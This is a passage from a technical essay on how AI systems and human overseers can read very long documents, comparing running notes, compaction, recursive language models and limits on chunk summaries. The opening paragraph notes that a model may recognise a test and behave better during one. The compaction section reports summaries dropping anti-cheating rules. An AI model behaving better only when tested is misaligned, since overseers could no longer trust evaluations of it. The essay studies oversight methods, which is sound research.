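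Overseers can also test the reader on questions whose answers they already know. They might plant 100 contradictions in long documents and count how many the model finds, or pay people to read a few documents in full and compare their findings with the model's. Alignment researchers call a broader version of this *sandwiching*, in which people who lack some expertise get the best results they can with a model's help, and researchers then check those results using experts or withheld answers. If the model finds 95 of the 100 planted contradictions, the overseer has a fair idea of how well it finds contradictions of that sort. The overseer learns much less from the score about kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant, or about a model that can recognize a test and behaves better during one.

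## The case for passing running notes from one reader to the next

A person who reads chunk 3 of the depot report with notes on chunks 1 and 2 in hand will understand it better than someone who starts there. The third approach applies this to a whole chain of readers, each of whom updates the notes:

new notes = *f*(old notes, next chunk)

*f* stands for whatever the reader does with the two texts. The notes start out empty and never exceed a fixed length. Whoever gives the final answer sees only the last version of the notes. In most of the systems described below, every reader is also given the question.

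Someone who sees only chunk 3 might well take the "she" who ignored the warning light at half past ten for the cleaner mentioned later in the same chunk. If they also have the note "Lind on duty until ten, then Okafor", they can tell that Okafor was on duty by then and write "Okafor ignored a warning light at 10.30", which gives later readers the right name.

Notes work well for the box count too. A running total goes from 400 to 750 to 1,050, and the last reader sees that it exceeds the 1,000 boxes in the depot. The total takes only a few characters, however many rooms there are. The cabinet is harder because notes only pass information forward. The reader of chunk 1 starts with empty notes, so it has no more reason to mention a cabinet than a reader working alone.

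### Chain-of-Agents

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built from ordinary language models with no extra training. "Worker" models read the chunks in order. Each gets the question, one chunk and the previous worker's message, all within an 8,000-token window, and writes a new message with the evidence found so far. A "manager" model answers from the last message alone. When the last worker answered the question instead, the score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, fell from 37 to 27.

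The team also tried separate readers that report to one combiner, using the same model and window. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100. HotpotQA and MuSiQue use Wikipedia passages, and their texts are much shorter than NarrativeQA's.

| How the model read the text | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate readers, one combiner | 50.6 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
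| Notes, first chunk to last | 53.6 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Notes, last chunk to first | 51.8 | 29.8 | 21.6 |
| Notes, random order | 56.1 | 34.6 | 23.6 |
| *Average number of chunks* | 2.4 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

Passing notes in document order beat using separate readers on these three sets and on the other five that Zhang and colleagues compared. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of notes somewhat. Each separate reader sent nothing if it judged its chunk to contain nothing useful, so it discarded the first half of a two-step answer whenever that half looked irrelevant on its own. Better instructions might have prevented this. The Wikipedia texts also filled fewer than three chunks on average, so only NarrativeQA tested a long chain.

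Claude 3 Opus scored 24 on NarrativeQA when notes were passed along a chain of readers, and under 7 when it read up to 200,000 tokens at once. The gap is weak evidence of how today's models perform when they read a whole document, because Claude 3 Opus is a 2024 model and long-winded answers score lower on a measure based on words shared with the reference answer.

### Training a model to take notes

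Chain-of-Agents relies on the model's existing ability to choose what to write down. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose better. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and, after each chunk, replaces its notes with a new version of at most 1,024 tokens. During training, it attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then makes every step of the better-than-average attempts, including the note-taking, more likely and every step of the others less likely.

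The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot distinguish concise notes from cluttered ones that lead to the same answer.

The training texts had at most 60,000 tokens, but the skill carried over to much longer ones. The test questions required combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, hidden among unrelated articles. The larger of two trained models scored 80% at 7,000 tokens, 76% at 896,000 and 71% at 3.5 million, which takes about 700 updates. A related model with a million-token window read the texts directly, and its score fell from 60% to zero at 896,000. When Yu and colleagues moved the key facts, for example putting one group at the very beginning and the other at the very end, the score never dropped by more than about four points, or five questions out of 128.

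This result is impressive, but a much simpler method came close. The untrained model, given only the eight articles most similar to the question, scored 74% at 896,000 tokens and 65% at 3.5 million. A model can therefore do well on the test by keeping a few facts that a search can mostly find. The test doesn't show that notes can accumulate many weak hints, like those in the depot's temperature log.

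Several systems from 2026 build on MemAgent. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026) lets the model decide whether to update its notes after each chunk and when to stop reading. *MemDuet* (2026) first scans the chunks in parallel, then updates the notes only from those that pass a second check. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the model builds an organized store of notes before it sees any question, which is closer to an overseer's situation. But it can still search the original text when the question arrives, so it doesn't have to rely on the notes alone.

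### Compaction

Running notes are already in everyday use, because AI agents that work for hours produce long documents of their own. Every command, result and piece of reasoning goes into the context window. When the window is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95%, the surrounding software prompts the model to summarize its work so far and discards the history, and the model continues from the summary. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI use this process, called *compaction*. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes it as a recurring update, since each summary is part of the input to the next. The software may keep the full history in storage, but as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes, whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model.

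Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much compaction hurts. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper, and forced compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Compaction made no measurable difference for two models with million-token windows. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on the paper task with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. No alternative beat a plain summary, not even one that also saved the full history to a file. The team ran each set-up only twice per task, so it could have missed small effects.

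Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found much larger losses. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run partway, and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed. It finished 57% of the tasks on average, and 69% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The limit on actions explains some of the loss, because a run that needed more actions to succeed counts as a failure.

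The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the work is stored. In Chen and colleagues' web-search tasks, everything the agent had learned was in its history, and success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came at three quarters. In the programming tasks, success rose from 64% to 86% with later compaction, because by then much of the work was in files that the agent could reopen. Salle and colleagues explain their own results the same way. Someone reading a long report through notes is in the same position as the search agent, unless they are allowed to go back to the text.

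Summaries lose instructions more often than results. One of Salle and colleagues' tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original program. The first summary left out about one of the three on average, and after ten compactions about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This is worrying for oversight, because the model left the rules out even though they were recognizable as rules.

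### How notes go wrong

Yu and colleagues published step-by-step accounts of three MemAgent failures. One repeats the cabinet problem, even though the model had the question from the start. The question asked for the younger brother of a guest star in a television episode called "The Hard Easy". At chunk 143 the model read that the actor Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but it described this as not directly relevant and left it out of the notes. At chunk 215 it read that Doyle-Murray was in the episode, but the notes did not contain his brother's name.

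Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a test around this weakness in *MemReread*. An early passage might say that an event took place at location M, and a much later one that M is in City A and that the event is of a type the question asks about. The reader can't tell which of the earlier events to count until reaching the later passage. A system that could search its own old notes did worse on this test than the same model without notes. Searching old notes cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and Ji and colleagues think the irrelevant material it brought back also hurt the model's performance.

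Notes can also lose facts that a reader did write down. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, measured this for a version of MemAgent without the special training. The share of correct answers that ever appeared in the notes stayed roughly constant as texts got longer, but the share of those still there at the end fell below 30% at 896,000 tokens. If each update had a 99% chance of preserving a given fact, the fact would have only a 16% chance of surviving 180 updates, about the number needed for a text of that length. At 99.9% the chance would be 84%. The large effect of such a small improvement per update may be why training helps so much. A stronger model can also help. With a model of 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, 78% of the answers survived.

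In another published failure, the loss of a fact from the notes led to a false statement. The model had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed a singer named Sachin Warrier. The notes had filled up with the addresses of unrelated companies, so when the model read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai, it added this fact at the end, where the length limit cut it off. While tidying the notes later, it attached another company's address, in Faridabad, to Tata. More than a hundred chunks later, it read that Warrier had worked for Tata and concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

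A person checking that one update against the previous notes could have caught the Faridabad mistake, since nothing in those notes linked Tata to that city. The same person would have approved the update that dropped Bill Murray, because he looked irrelevant at that point. Checking notes one step at a time therefore catches invented facts much better than omitted ones.

Early mistakes can also persist. In the third case, the question asked for the population of the "country" that contains a lake in Brown County, Kansas. The model took this to mean the United States, and kept that interpretation even after its notes included the county's population of 9,984. The question looks like a misprint for "county", so the model was arguably right to take it literally, but the case still shows how hard a first interpretation is to change. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in compaction, where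 some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled and the agent then tended to stop too early.

### Reading order and speed

Each update depends on the notes so far, so reading the same chunks in a different order can produce a different answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reading backwards lowered the score on MuSiQue by seven points. But language models also vary from run to run, so the team's experiment with repeated readings is more informative. They had each text read five times and counted only the best answer. On HotpotQA, five readings in document order scored 67 and five in random orders scored 76, so varying the order helped more than repetition alone. On NarrativeQA, random orders did no better than document order. These scores also depend on knowing the correct answer, which is needed to pick the best of the five. When a model had to choose among the five random-order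 readings of HotpotQA, the score was 59.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, tried to find a better reading order in advance. Their program measures how similar each pair of chunks is, links the chunks into a tree that favours the most similar pairs, and reads outwards from the chunk closest to the question. On multiple-choice questions about books, this raised scores from 83% to 85% for GPT-4.1, from 65% to 70% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 25% to 30% for Qwen-3-14B, a smaller model. I would not put much weight on the GPT-4.1-mini gain, because that model scored about 73% in ordinary document order elsewhere in the paper.

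No single order suits every dependency. Someone who reads the depot report backwards learns about the blocked vent first and may recognize the cabinet when they reach chunk 1. But they meet "she" before they see Ms Okafor's name, and have to keep an unidentified woman in the notes until they reach chunk 2. Sorting the chunks by similarity helps only if the program can tell that a cabinet and a vent are related.

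Working in sequence is also slow. In Li and colleagues' tests, MemAgent took 225 seconds to read 896,000 tokens. With enough hardware, separate readers could finish in little more time than it takes to read one chunk. The delay is usually tolerable for models, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The delay is much worse for people. If 100 reviewers each need an hour, a chain takes 100 hours, while separate readers can finish in an hour plus the time to combine their reports.

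### What helps

Longer notes help less than one might expect. In the longest texts, Li and colleagues' basic system lost more than 70% of the answers it had found, whether its notes held 1,024 tokens or 4,096. When Yu and colleagues lengthened the notes by the same amount and shortened the chunks to fit the window, average scores on five sets of questions fell slightly, from 51 to 48.5. Some questions do need notes nearly as long as the text, but in these tests the main problem was that the model kept rewriting all of its notes.

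Li and colleagues addressed this problem by splitting the 4,096-token notes into four equal parts and letting each update change only the part that had gone longest without a change. The share of answers that survived rose to 74%, and accuracy at 896,000 tokens rose from 22% to 50%. Letting the model choose which part to rewrite worked slightly worse than this rule. MemAgent's training did better still on the same kind of test, at 76%, but it requires access to the model's weights.

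Other structures protect particular kinds of information. For example, software can pass on the user's original rules word for word instead of relying on each summary to repeat them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes that an agent label its steps as it works, so that the software can identify which ones it still needs. These methods help with facts that someone has recognized as important, so they would not help with the cabinet.

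Telling readers the question in advance has the same limit. Chain-of-Agents and MemAgent both do it, and MemAgent still discarded Bill Murray.

A second pass is the most promising remedy for the cabinet, because the reader of chunk 1 then already knows about the blocked vent. Ji and colleagues tested this with a small model on questions that combine several facts, in texts of up to a million tokens. Average accuracy was 47% after one pass and 54% after four. It reached 58% when the model used its notes after each pass to work out what was missing, then read again with that narrower question. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from rereading alone. The full method took three to four times as long as MemAgent, and it still depends on the first pass leaving some trace of the problem, which four innocent-looking facts about a temperature log may not do.

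## The case for letting readers go back to the text

A second pass through the whole document is a slow way to find one detail, such as a cabinet. With re-reading, the original text stays available, and a coordinating reader uses the answers so far to decide which part to open next and what question to answer there.

The reader of chunk 1 then no longer has to foresee that the cabinet will matter. If the first summary leaves it out, the coordinator can still find it with a second look. But the coordinator needs a reason to look again, and most doubts about re-reading concern where that reason comes from.

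### Pointers in HCH

Alignment researchers ran into this problem early, while working out what HCH could do. In its simplest version, people who consult copies of themselves must write out everything a copy needs to know. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which mostly reviews Paul Christiano's work, points out that such a team could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first person. The solution is a *pointer*, a short label for a piece of text. A person can open the pointer to read the text, or pass it on without reading the text.

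For example, a worker might receive the task "Summarize the book #1". Opening #1 shows the first sentence and a new pointer, #2, which leads to the rest. The worker can open #2 or give it to an assistant with a question. Each worker still sees only a little at a time, but the team can read any sentence in the book as often as it likes.

Pointers can also lead to other workers, so someone who has asked the reader of chunk 1 about the stock of vaccine can come back later and ask what stood against the back wall. Researchers often call the version with these features *strong HCH*. Ought notes that nobody can save a real person's state of mind and return to it. A practical system would give the follow-up question and the first person's notes to a new person, who could also check the text itself if given a pointer to chunk 1.

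### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, turned the pointer into a variable in a computer program. (They are a different team from the one behind Chain-of-Agents.) Their system works as follows:

1. The software loads the whole text into a variable in a Python programming environment. The main model gets the question, the length of the text and instructions for reaching it, but not the text itself.
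2. The main model writes code. The code can search the text for a phrase, cut it into slices, or call a language model on any slice with any question.
3. The environment runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The main model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The main model writes more code in light of that output, and continues until it has a final answer. It can return the answer straight from a variable, so the answer may be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

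The *recursion depth* is the number of levels of calls. At depth 0 the code cannot call a model, and at depth 1 it can call an ordinary language model. At greater depths, each call can start a complete system of the same kind, with its own variables and code.

In one run, GPT-5 had access to 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens and had to find out who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. It searched for words from the question and for place names it already associated with such festivals. One hit looked promising, so GPT-5 sent that article to a second model, which named the winner. Two more calls confirmed the name, and the whole run cost about eight cents.

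Because the calls happen inside code, a few lines can start a great many of them. This loop asks a question about every pair of chunks:

```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        findings.append(ask(question, chunk[i], chunk[j]))
```

For 200 chunks, the loop makes 19,900 calls, one for each pair. A model that had to write out each request separately would run out of room long before finishing. The reader of chunks 1 and 4 sees the cabinet and the vent together, even if nobody suspected a link between them.

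### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues compared their recursive system with several alternatives on four sets of questions. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software projects, and each BrowseComp-Plus question requires information from several of 1,000 documents. The answers in OOLONG are counts over a long list, and those in OOLONG-Pairs are pairs of entries from the same kind of list. The alternatives included CodeAct, an agent that gets the text in its context window and can run code, and OpenCode, a widely used coding agent. The recursive system used GPT-5 as its main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for recursive calls. Scores run from 0 to 100.

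| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with a search tool | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with calls to a model | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
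| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| *Length in tokens* | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |

The zeros for BrowseComp-Plus mean little, because those texts were far too long for GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. Some of the CodeQA texts were also too long.

The results on OOLONG-Pairs are more interesting because its texts fit easily in the model's context window. Each text is a list of general-knowledge questions, each with its date and the number of the user who asked it. One task is to list every pair of users in which one user asked exactly one question with a numerical answer, and the other asked at least one about a place and at least one about a description or abstract concept. The questions aren't labeled by type, so the model has to classify them.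 The score penalizes both missing pairs and wrong ones. GPT-5 alone and the compaction agent each scored 0.1, while the recursive system scored 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3.

Despite its name, OOLONG-Pairs doesn't require a model to read two entries together. In one published run, the model sent the questions out in batches to be sorted by type. Ordinary code then found the 131 users who met the condition and formed all 8,515 pairs. The language models' work grew in proportion to the length of the list, and only the code handled pairs. This suggests that GPT-5 alone did badly partly because it had to write out thousands of pairs itself. The result is good evidence that model calls inside code help with large, well-defined jobs, but it does little to show that such a system would connect a cabinet with a vent, because the benchmark's question already specifies what to look for in every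 entry.

On two of the four sets, a simpler system did about as well. With the text in a file, OpenCode scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, above every version of the recursive system, and 64.0 on CodeQA, above all but one. The gap on BrowseComp-Plus is only three questions out of 150. With the text placed directly in its window, OpenCode scored 0 and 18.0 on the same two sets. So most of the benefit there came from keeping the text outside the window and opening parts of it, which both systems do. Recursion doesn't explain all of the recursive system's lead on OOLONG-Pairs either, because the version that could not call a model scored 43.9 there, against OpenCode's 4.8.

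Deeper recursion sometimes lowered scores. With a different main model, Qwen3-Coder, the CodeQA score fell steadily from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3. That model often made mistakes in its code, and deeper recursion gave it more places to make them. In the run with 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had the complete list of pairs in a variable after its first step, but it repeated the work five times and then wrote out a different, wrong answer.

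Costs were moderate on average but hard to predict. On BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 system cost $0.99 per question, with a standard deviation of $1.22. Compaction cost $0.57, with a standard deviation of $0.10, but it used a much cheaper model to write its summaries. On OOLONG, the depth-2 system cost $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A typical run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but a few ran for a very long time. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made thousands of calls for a simple counting question where GPT-5 made about ten.

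### What the recursion theorem proves

There is a mathematical case for recursion too. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can pause its work, give a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and receive only the answer. Let *S* be the length of the longest context that any copy sees. It must be at least as long as the input. They prove that

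TIME(2^O(*S*)) ⊆ RM(O(*S*), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*. The right side is the set a recursive model can solve when every context is at most a fixed multiple of *S*, with no limit on the depth or the total amount of writing. A model that reasons entirely in one context, without erasing anything, would need an exponentially longer context for the same problems.

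A simple computer that changes one memory cell at a time and runs for a billion steps shows why small contexts are enough. A cell's contents at the last step depend only on that cell and its neighbours one step earlier. A model can therefore work them out by calling copies of itself on those earlier cells, and the copies can do the same for the step before, and so on back to the input. Each call has to specify only a cell and a step, and the step number has at most ten digits. Unfinished calls can be stored outside the context window.

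That example also shows how impractical the method can be. The chain of questions is a billion levels deep, and each question leads to several more, so without saved answers the number of calls becomes enormous. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion below a fixed depth limit can solve only what a single context with good summaries could solve. All the systems in the table above stay below such a limit. In practice, recursion of depth 1 still beat compaction by 58 points on OOLONG-Pairs, so we can infer little from the equivalence about the mistakes actual models make when they summarize.

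For long documents, the main limitation is that *S* must be at least as long as the input. The theorem covers long reasoning about a text that fits in the window. It doesn't show that recursion can make up for a window too small for the document, and Yang and colleagues say that recursion alone cannot help a model find a fact hidden in a long text. To find it, the model needs another way to reach the text, such as pointers or code.

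The theorem also proves only that a suitable way to split each problem exists. In the experiments, an exact program supplied the split. The team trained a small model on records of a standard method of solving logic puzzles that tries a value for one variable and backtracks if that fails. Guessing would get 50% of the puzzles right, while the model got 98% of easy ones, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which it had not seen in training.

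Models do less reliably when they must work out for themselves how to split a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made up of connected subproblems. Recursion raised the share it solved from 39% to 51% overall, but lowered it from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. With explicit hints on how to split the problems, the overall share rose to 66%, and the shares in mathematics and computer science rose slightly above their original levels. Without recursion, the hints lowered GPT-5.2's overall score, so they helped only a system that could act on them.

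Recursion may also help models learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared models that see all the earlier work with models that see only the current subproblem. On problems like those in training, the models that saw everything caught up once they had enough examples. On somewhat longer problems their accuracy collapsed, while the models that saw only the subproblem stayed accurate. A model that sees everything can learn a bad shortcut, such as copying a nearby number that always matched the answer in training. This argument holds only if the right answer to a subproblem depends on nothing outside the subproblem's own text. Cross-chunk dependencies break that condition, so whoever asks about page 12 of the loan agreement also has to pass on the definition from page 140.

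### Two later systems

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) criticizes recursive language models for splitting tasks in a way fixed in advance, by cutting up a long input. Its system, DOLORES, gives the model examples of how people break down different kinds of problems. At each step, the model writes a small program that mixes exact code, single judgments by a language model, and parts that need further splitting. DOLORES beat the strongest competing system by 24.8% on average across four sets of tasks. A version with 8 billion parameters also beat every competitor with 32 billion in more than half of the comparisons. The competitors tended to put too much into a single call, then stop early or invent facts. As with the hints for LongCoT-mini, people supplied much of the knowledge of how to split the work.

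*SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) combines separate chunk readers with re-reading, for reviews that draw on many documents. The system first designs a table based on the question. For a question about long-term borrowing, the columns might be the company, the type of debt, the stated reason and the period. A model then reads each chunk separately and fills in rows, recording which passage supports each value and why.

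The resulting table is full of duplicates and contradictions. A second model groups the rows that seem to concern the same thing, such as one company in one year, and goes back to the recorded passages to determine what is wrong. Two rows may repeat, complete or contradict each other, or only seem to conflict because they measure different things. The model then writes database commands to fix the table, checks that they had the intended effect, and reverses them if they did not.

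SLIDERS answered 90% of questions correctly on a version of BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 55% on a new set with 100 financial filings totaling 36 million tokens, and 79% on one with 100 Wikipedia articles. The best alternative scored 27 points lower on the filings and 19 points lower on the articles. The alternatives included a recursive language model running on GPT-5. These sets include follow-up questions that the system didn't have when it built the table, so the scores partly reflect how well it predicted what people would ask later.

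A table like this would probably catch the contradiction about the generator if it had columns for equipment, place and date. The two generator rows would be in the same group, and the model would reopen both passages. The table would probably omit the cabinet. Before filling in any rows, the system skips any chunk with nothing relevant to the columns. Even if chunk 1 passed that check because it mentions the generator, the table would have no column for furniture. Joshi and colleagues' system can return to a passage only if a chunk reader recorded something from it.

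### Having to suspect a connection first

That is one form of the main objection to re-reading. A coordinator goes back to a passage because something made it seem worth opening, so it may miss the connections that nobody suspects. In the stew example, GPT-5 found the right article because the question contained good search terms, but an overseer who asks whether anything is wrong with a report gives the coordinator almost no terms to search for.

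This is more serious for some dependencies than for others. The blocked vent and the unexplained "she" are easy cases because each raises an obvious question, and a search for "back wall" leads directly to the cabinet. But someone who reads either sentence about the generator has no reason to look for the other, unless they have decided to check the location of every piece of equipment.

The best reply is to search every pair of chunks, which doesn't require anyone to suspect a connection first. If a text of *L* tokens has *n* chunks, the models read each chunk with each of the *n* − 1 others, for a total of (*n* − 1) × *L* tokens. For a fixed chunk size, doubling the text roughly quadruples the cost. Suppose the text has 10 million tokens and the model can read 272,000 at a time, at the GPT-5-mini price of about $0.25 per million. Two chunks of 136,000 tokens fit in the window, so there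 are 74 chunks and 2,701 pairs, and the search costs about $180. With chunks of 5,000 tokens, a model is less likely to overlook a detail, but there are about two million pairs and the search costs about $5,000.

Either sum is affordable for an important safety report, so false alarms may be the bigger problem. If a model wrongly reports a connection in one pair out of a hundred, there will be 27 false alarms with the larger chunks and about 20,000 with the smaller ones. Another round of models could sort through them, but it might also discard the real finding, especially if it involves something as ordinary as a cabinet.

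Larger groups soon become too expensive. If four chunks fill the window, reading every group of four in the same text would cost about $1.3 million. This doesn't matter for the depot's box numbers, since a system can collect the four figures and add them up. The temperature log is harder, but two facts already look odd together. The log has a reading for every hour, yet the depot's only thermometer had a flat battery in the morning. A model given both facts might flag the mismatch, go back to the text for anything else about the log, and find the request for a blank sheet. Pairwise search could thus prompt re-reading, but it would not help when the hints are so slight that no two of them stand out.

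Grouping passages that mention the same person, object or place, as SLIDERS does with its rows, greatly reduces the work of searching. It works for the generator, and for the cabinet too if "the back wall of the corridor" counts as a place. But it again requires deciding in advance what kinds of connection matter.

Re-reading helps with oversight because the software can record every passage a model opens. In the stew example, such a record would show that the model read one article closely and that the code only searched the others for keywords. That is fine for finding the winner of a pageant, but if the model had concluded that 1,000 safety documents contained no problems, the same record would show that the conclusion was nearly worthless. For HCH, Ought proposed something similar, a command that gives any worker a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers, so that the team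 can look for failures that no single worker could see. But the record of a large search is itself a long document, and Ought warns that reviewing it in small pieces will probably be difficult for the same reasons as the original task.

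## What short summaries of each piece can and cannot preserve

All four approaches depend on how much information must pass between chunks. One number per chunk is enough for the depot's box count. For some other properties, one can prove that no short summary is enough, however skilled the reader is.

Suppose a document consists of a chunk *x* followed by a chunk *y*. A property *f* is *composable* if there is a way to summarize, *s*, with a fixed maximum length, and a way to combine, *c*, such that

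*f*(*xy*) = *c*(*s*(*x*), *s*(*y*))

for every possible *x* and *y*. In a decomposition tree, the combiner must also be able to work out *s*(*xy*), because the combiner above it needs a summary of both chunks together. The definition assumes that everyone knows *f* in advance and makes no mistakes. If a property isn't composable even then, better models and better instructions won't help. People can only allow longer summaries, go back to the text, or accept an approximate answer.

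### Sums, averages and medians

Database designers had this problem long before language models existed. A large company keeps its sales records in many parts, and it is faster to process the parts separately and then combine the results. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, divide such calculations into three classes:

- A calculation is *distributive* if one result from each part is enough. Sums, counts, minimums and maximums are distributive.
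- It is *algebraic* if a fixed number of values from each part is enough, however large the part. An average, for example, takes a sum and a count.
- It is *holistic* if no fixed number of values is enough. The median (the middle value) and the most frequent value are holistic.

Here are nine numbers in three chunks, with the results a combiner would get from different kinds of report.

| What each reader reports | {1, 8, 9} | {2, 6, 7} | {3, 4, 5} | Combined result | Correct answer |
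| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 18 | 15 | 12 | 45 | 45 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second smallest | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Two smallest | 1, 8 | 2, 6 | 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The mean comes out right only because the chunks are the same size. If the first chunk had the first six numbers and the second had the other three, the means would be 5.5 and 4, which average 4.75 instead of 5. A combiner that also has the counts can weight the two means by them and get 5.

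Reporting only the second smallest number fails here as it did in Xu and colleagues' example, and reporting the two smallest fixes it. The same three reports also give the wrong median, but there is no such fix for the median. Suppose one chunk has 100 different numbers and the next has 99, so the median of all 199 is the 100th smallest. The median is the first chunk's largest number if the second chunk's numbers are all larger, and its smallest if they are all smaller. If some of the second chunk's numbers are smaller than everything in the first chunk and the rest are larger, the median can be any of the first chunk's other numbers. Someone who reads only the first chunk can't tell which case applies, so they have to report all 100 numbers.

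Gray and colleagues observe that people usually approximate medians instead of computing them exactly. They also point out that a summary can be easy to make but hard to keep up to date. If someone deletes the largest number in a chunk, a reader who kept only the maximum has to reread the whole chunk to find the new maximum. This could matter for a safety report that its authors keep revising.

### Summaries that merge

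*Mergeable summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) studies approximate summaries that can be combined in a tree. A type of summary is *mergeable* if any two can be combined into one summary of all their data, within the same limits on size and error. Errors therefore do not build up from level to level, whereas they seemed to in OpenAI's book summaries.

To find which suppliers a long document mentions most often, it isn't enough to record the most frequent one in each chunk, because a supplier might come second in every chunk and first overall. Agarwal and colleagues give a mergeable summary for this problem whose size depends only on the precision required. It takes on the order of 100 entries to get every count right to within 1% of all mentions. But a supplier, or any other item, that appears only once is far inside that margin of error, so the summary can lose it.

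Merging also makes poor use of space. *Storyboard* (2020) gives the example of a website whose operators want the 99th percentile of its response times over an hour, the time that only 1% of requests exceed. They have 12 five-minute summaries, each with an error of 12%. The merged summary has the same error, so the answer might really be the 87th percentile. A single summary of the whole hour, as large as the 12 together, would have an error of only 1%, but it couldn't answer questions about shorter periods.

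### Keeping track of a state

Some properties depend on the order of events but can still be worked out from short summaries of each part. For example, suppose an alarm has one button that switches it on and off, and a record of the night shows 1 for each hour in which someone pressed the button once and 0 for each hour in which nobody did. If the record is 11100100, four readers can take two hours each, in order, and report whether the number of presses was even or odd. Their reports are even, odd, odd and even, so the total is even and the alarm ends the night as it began.

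The depot's "she" is similar. To work out who is on duty at any point, the combiner needs only the name of the last person to take over in each earlier chunk, or a note that nobody did.

Readers who work separately sometimes need longer reports than readers who pass on running notes. If a system has ten possible states, a reader with notes knows the current one and can record it in four bits, where a *bit* is one yes-or-no answer. A separate reader doesn't know what state the system was in when their chunk began, so they may have to report where it would end up from each of the ten, which can take up to 34 bits. Neither figure depends on the length of the chunk.

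The *Myhill–Nerode theorem* gives the exact condition under which a machine with a fixed number of states can decide a property of a document. Two beginnings of a document are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same answer for both, so a summary never has to distinguish them. If the possible beginnings fall into a finite number of equivalent groups, a machine with one state per group can decide the property. Otherwise, no machine with a fixed number of states can.

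One property that fails this test is whether more boxes arrived at a warehouse than left it. A beginning with a surplus of three boxes is not equivalent to one with a surplus of four, because if three more boxes leave, only the second warehouse still has a surplus. There are as many groups as possible surpluses, so the property isn't strictly composable. But writing down a number as large as a million takes only 20 bits, so the failure hardly matters in practice. (Gray and colleagues avoid the issue by counting stored values instead of bits.)

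### When the summary must be as long as the list

Suppose a report can name only three companies, A, B and C, and the task is to determine whether its two halves name any of the same ones. The first half may name any of eight combinations, including none. If its reader may send only two bits, there are four possible messages, so by the *pigeonhole principle* at least two combinations must share a message.

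Suppose the reader sends the same message for "A and B" as for "A and C", and the second half names only B. The correct answer is yes in the first case and no in the second, but the recipient has the same information in both cases and must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The same argument works for any two different combinations, because at least one company appears in only one of them.

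With *n* companies there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the message needs at least *n* bits. Computer scientists call this setting *one-way communication*. The recipient of the message can read the whole second half, so a combiner who sees only a summary of that half needs a message at least as long.

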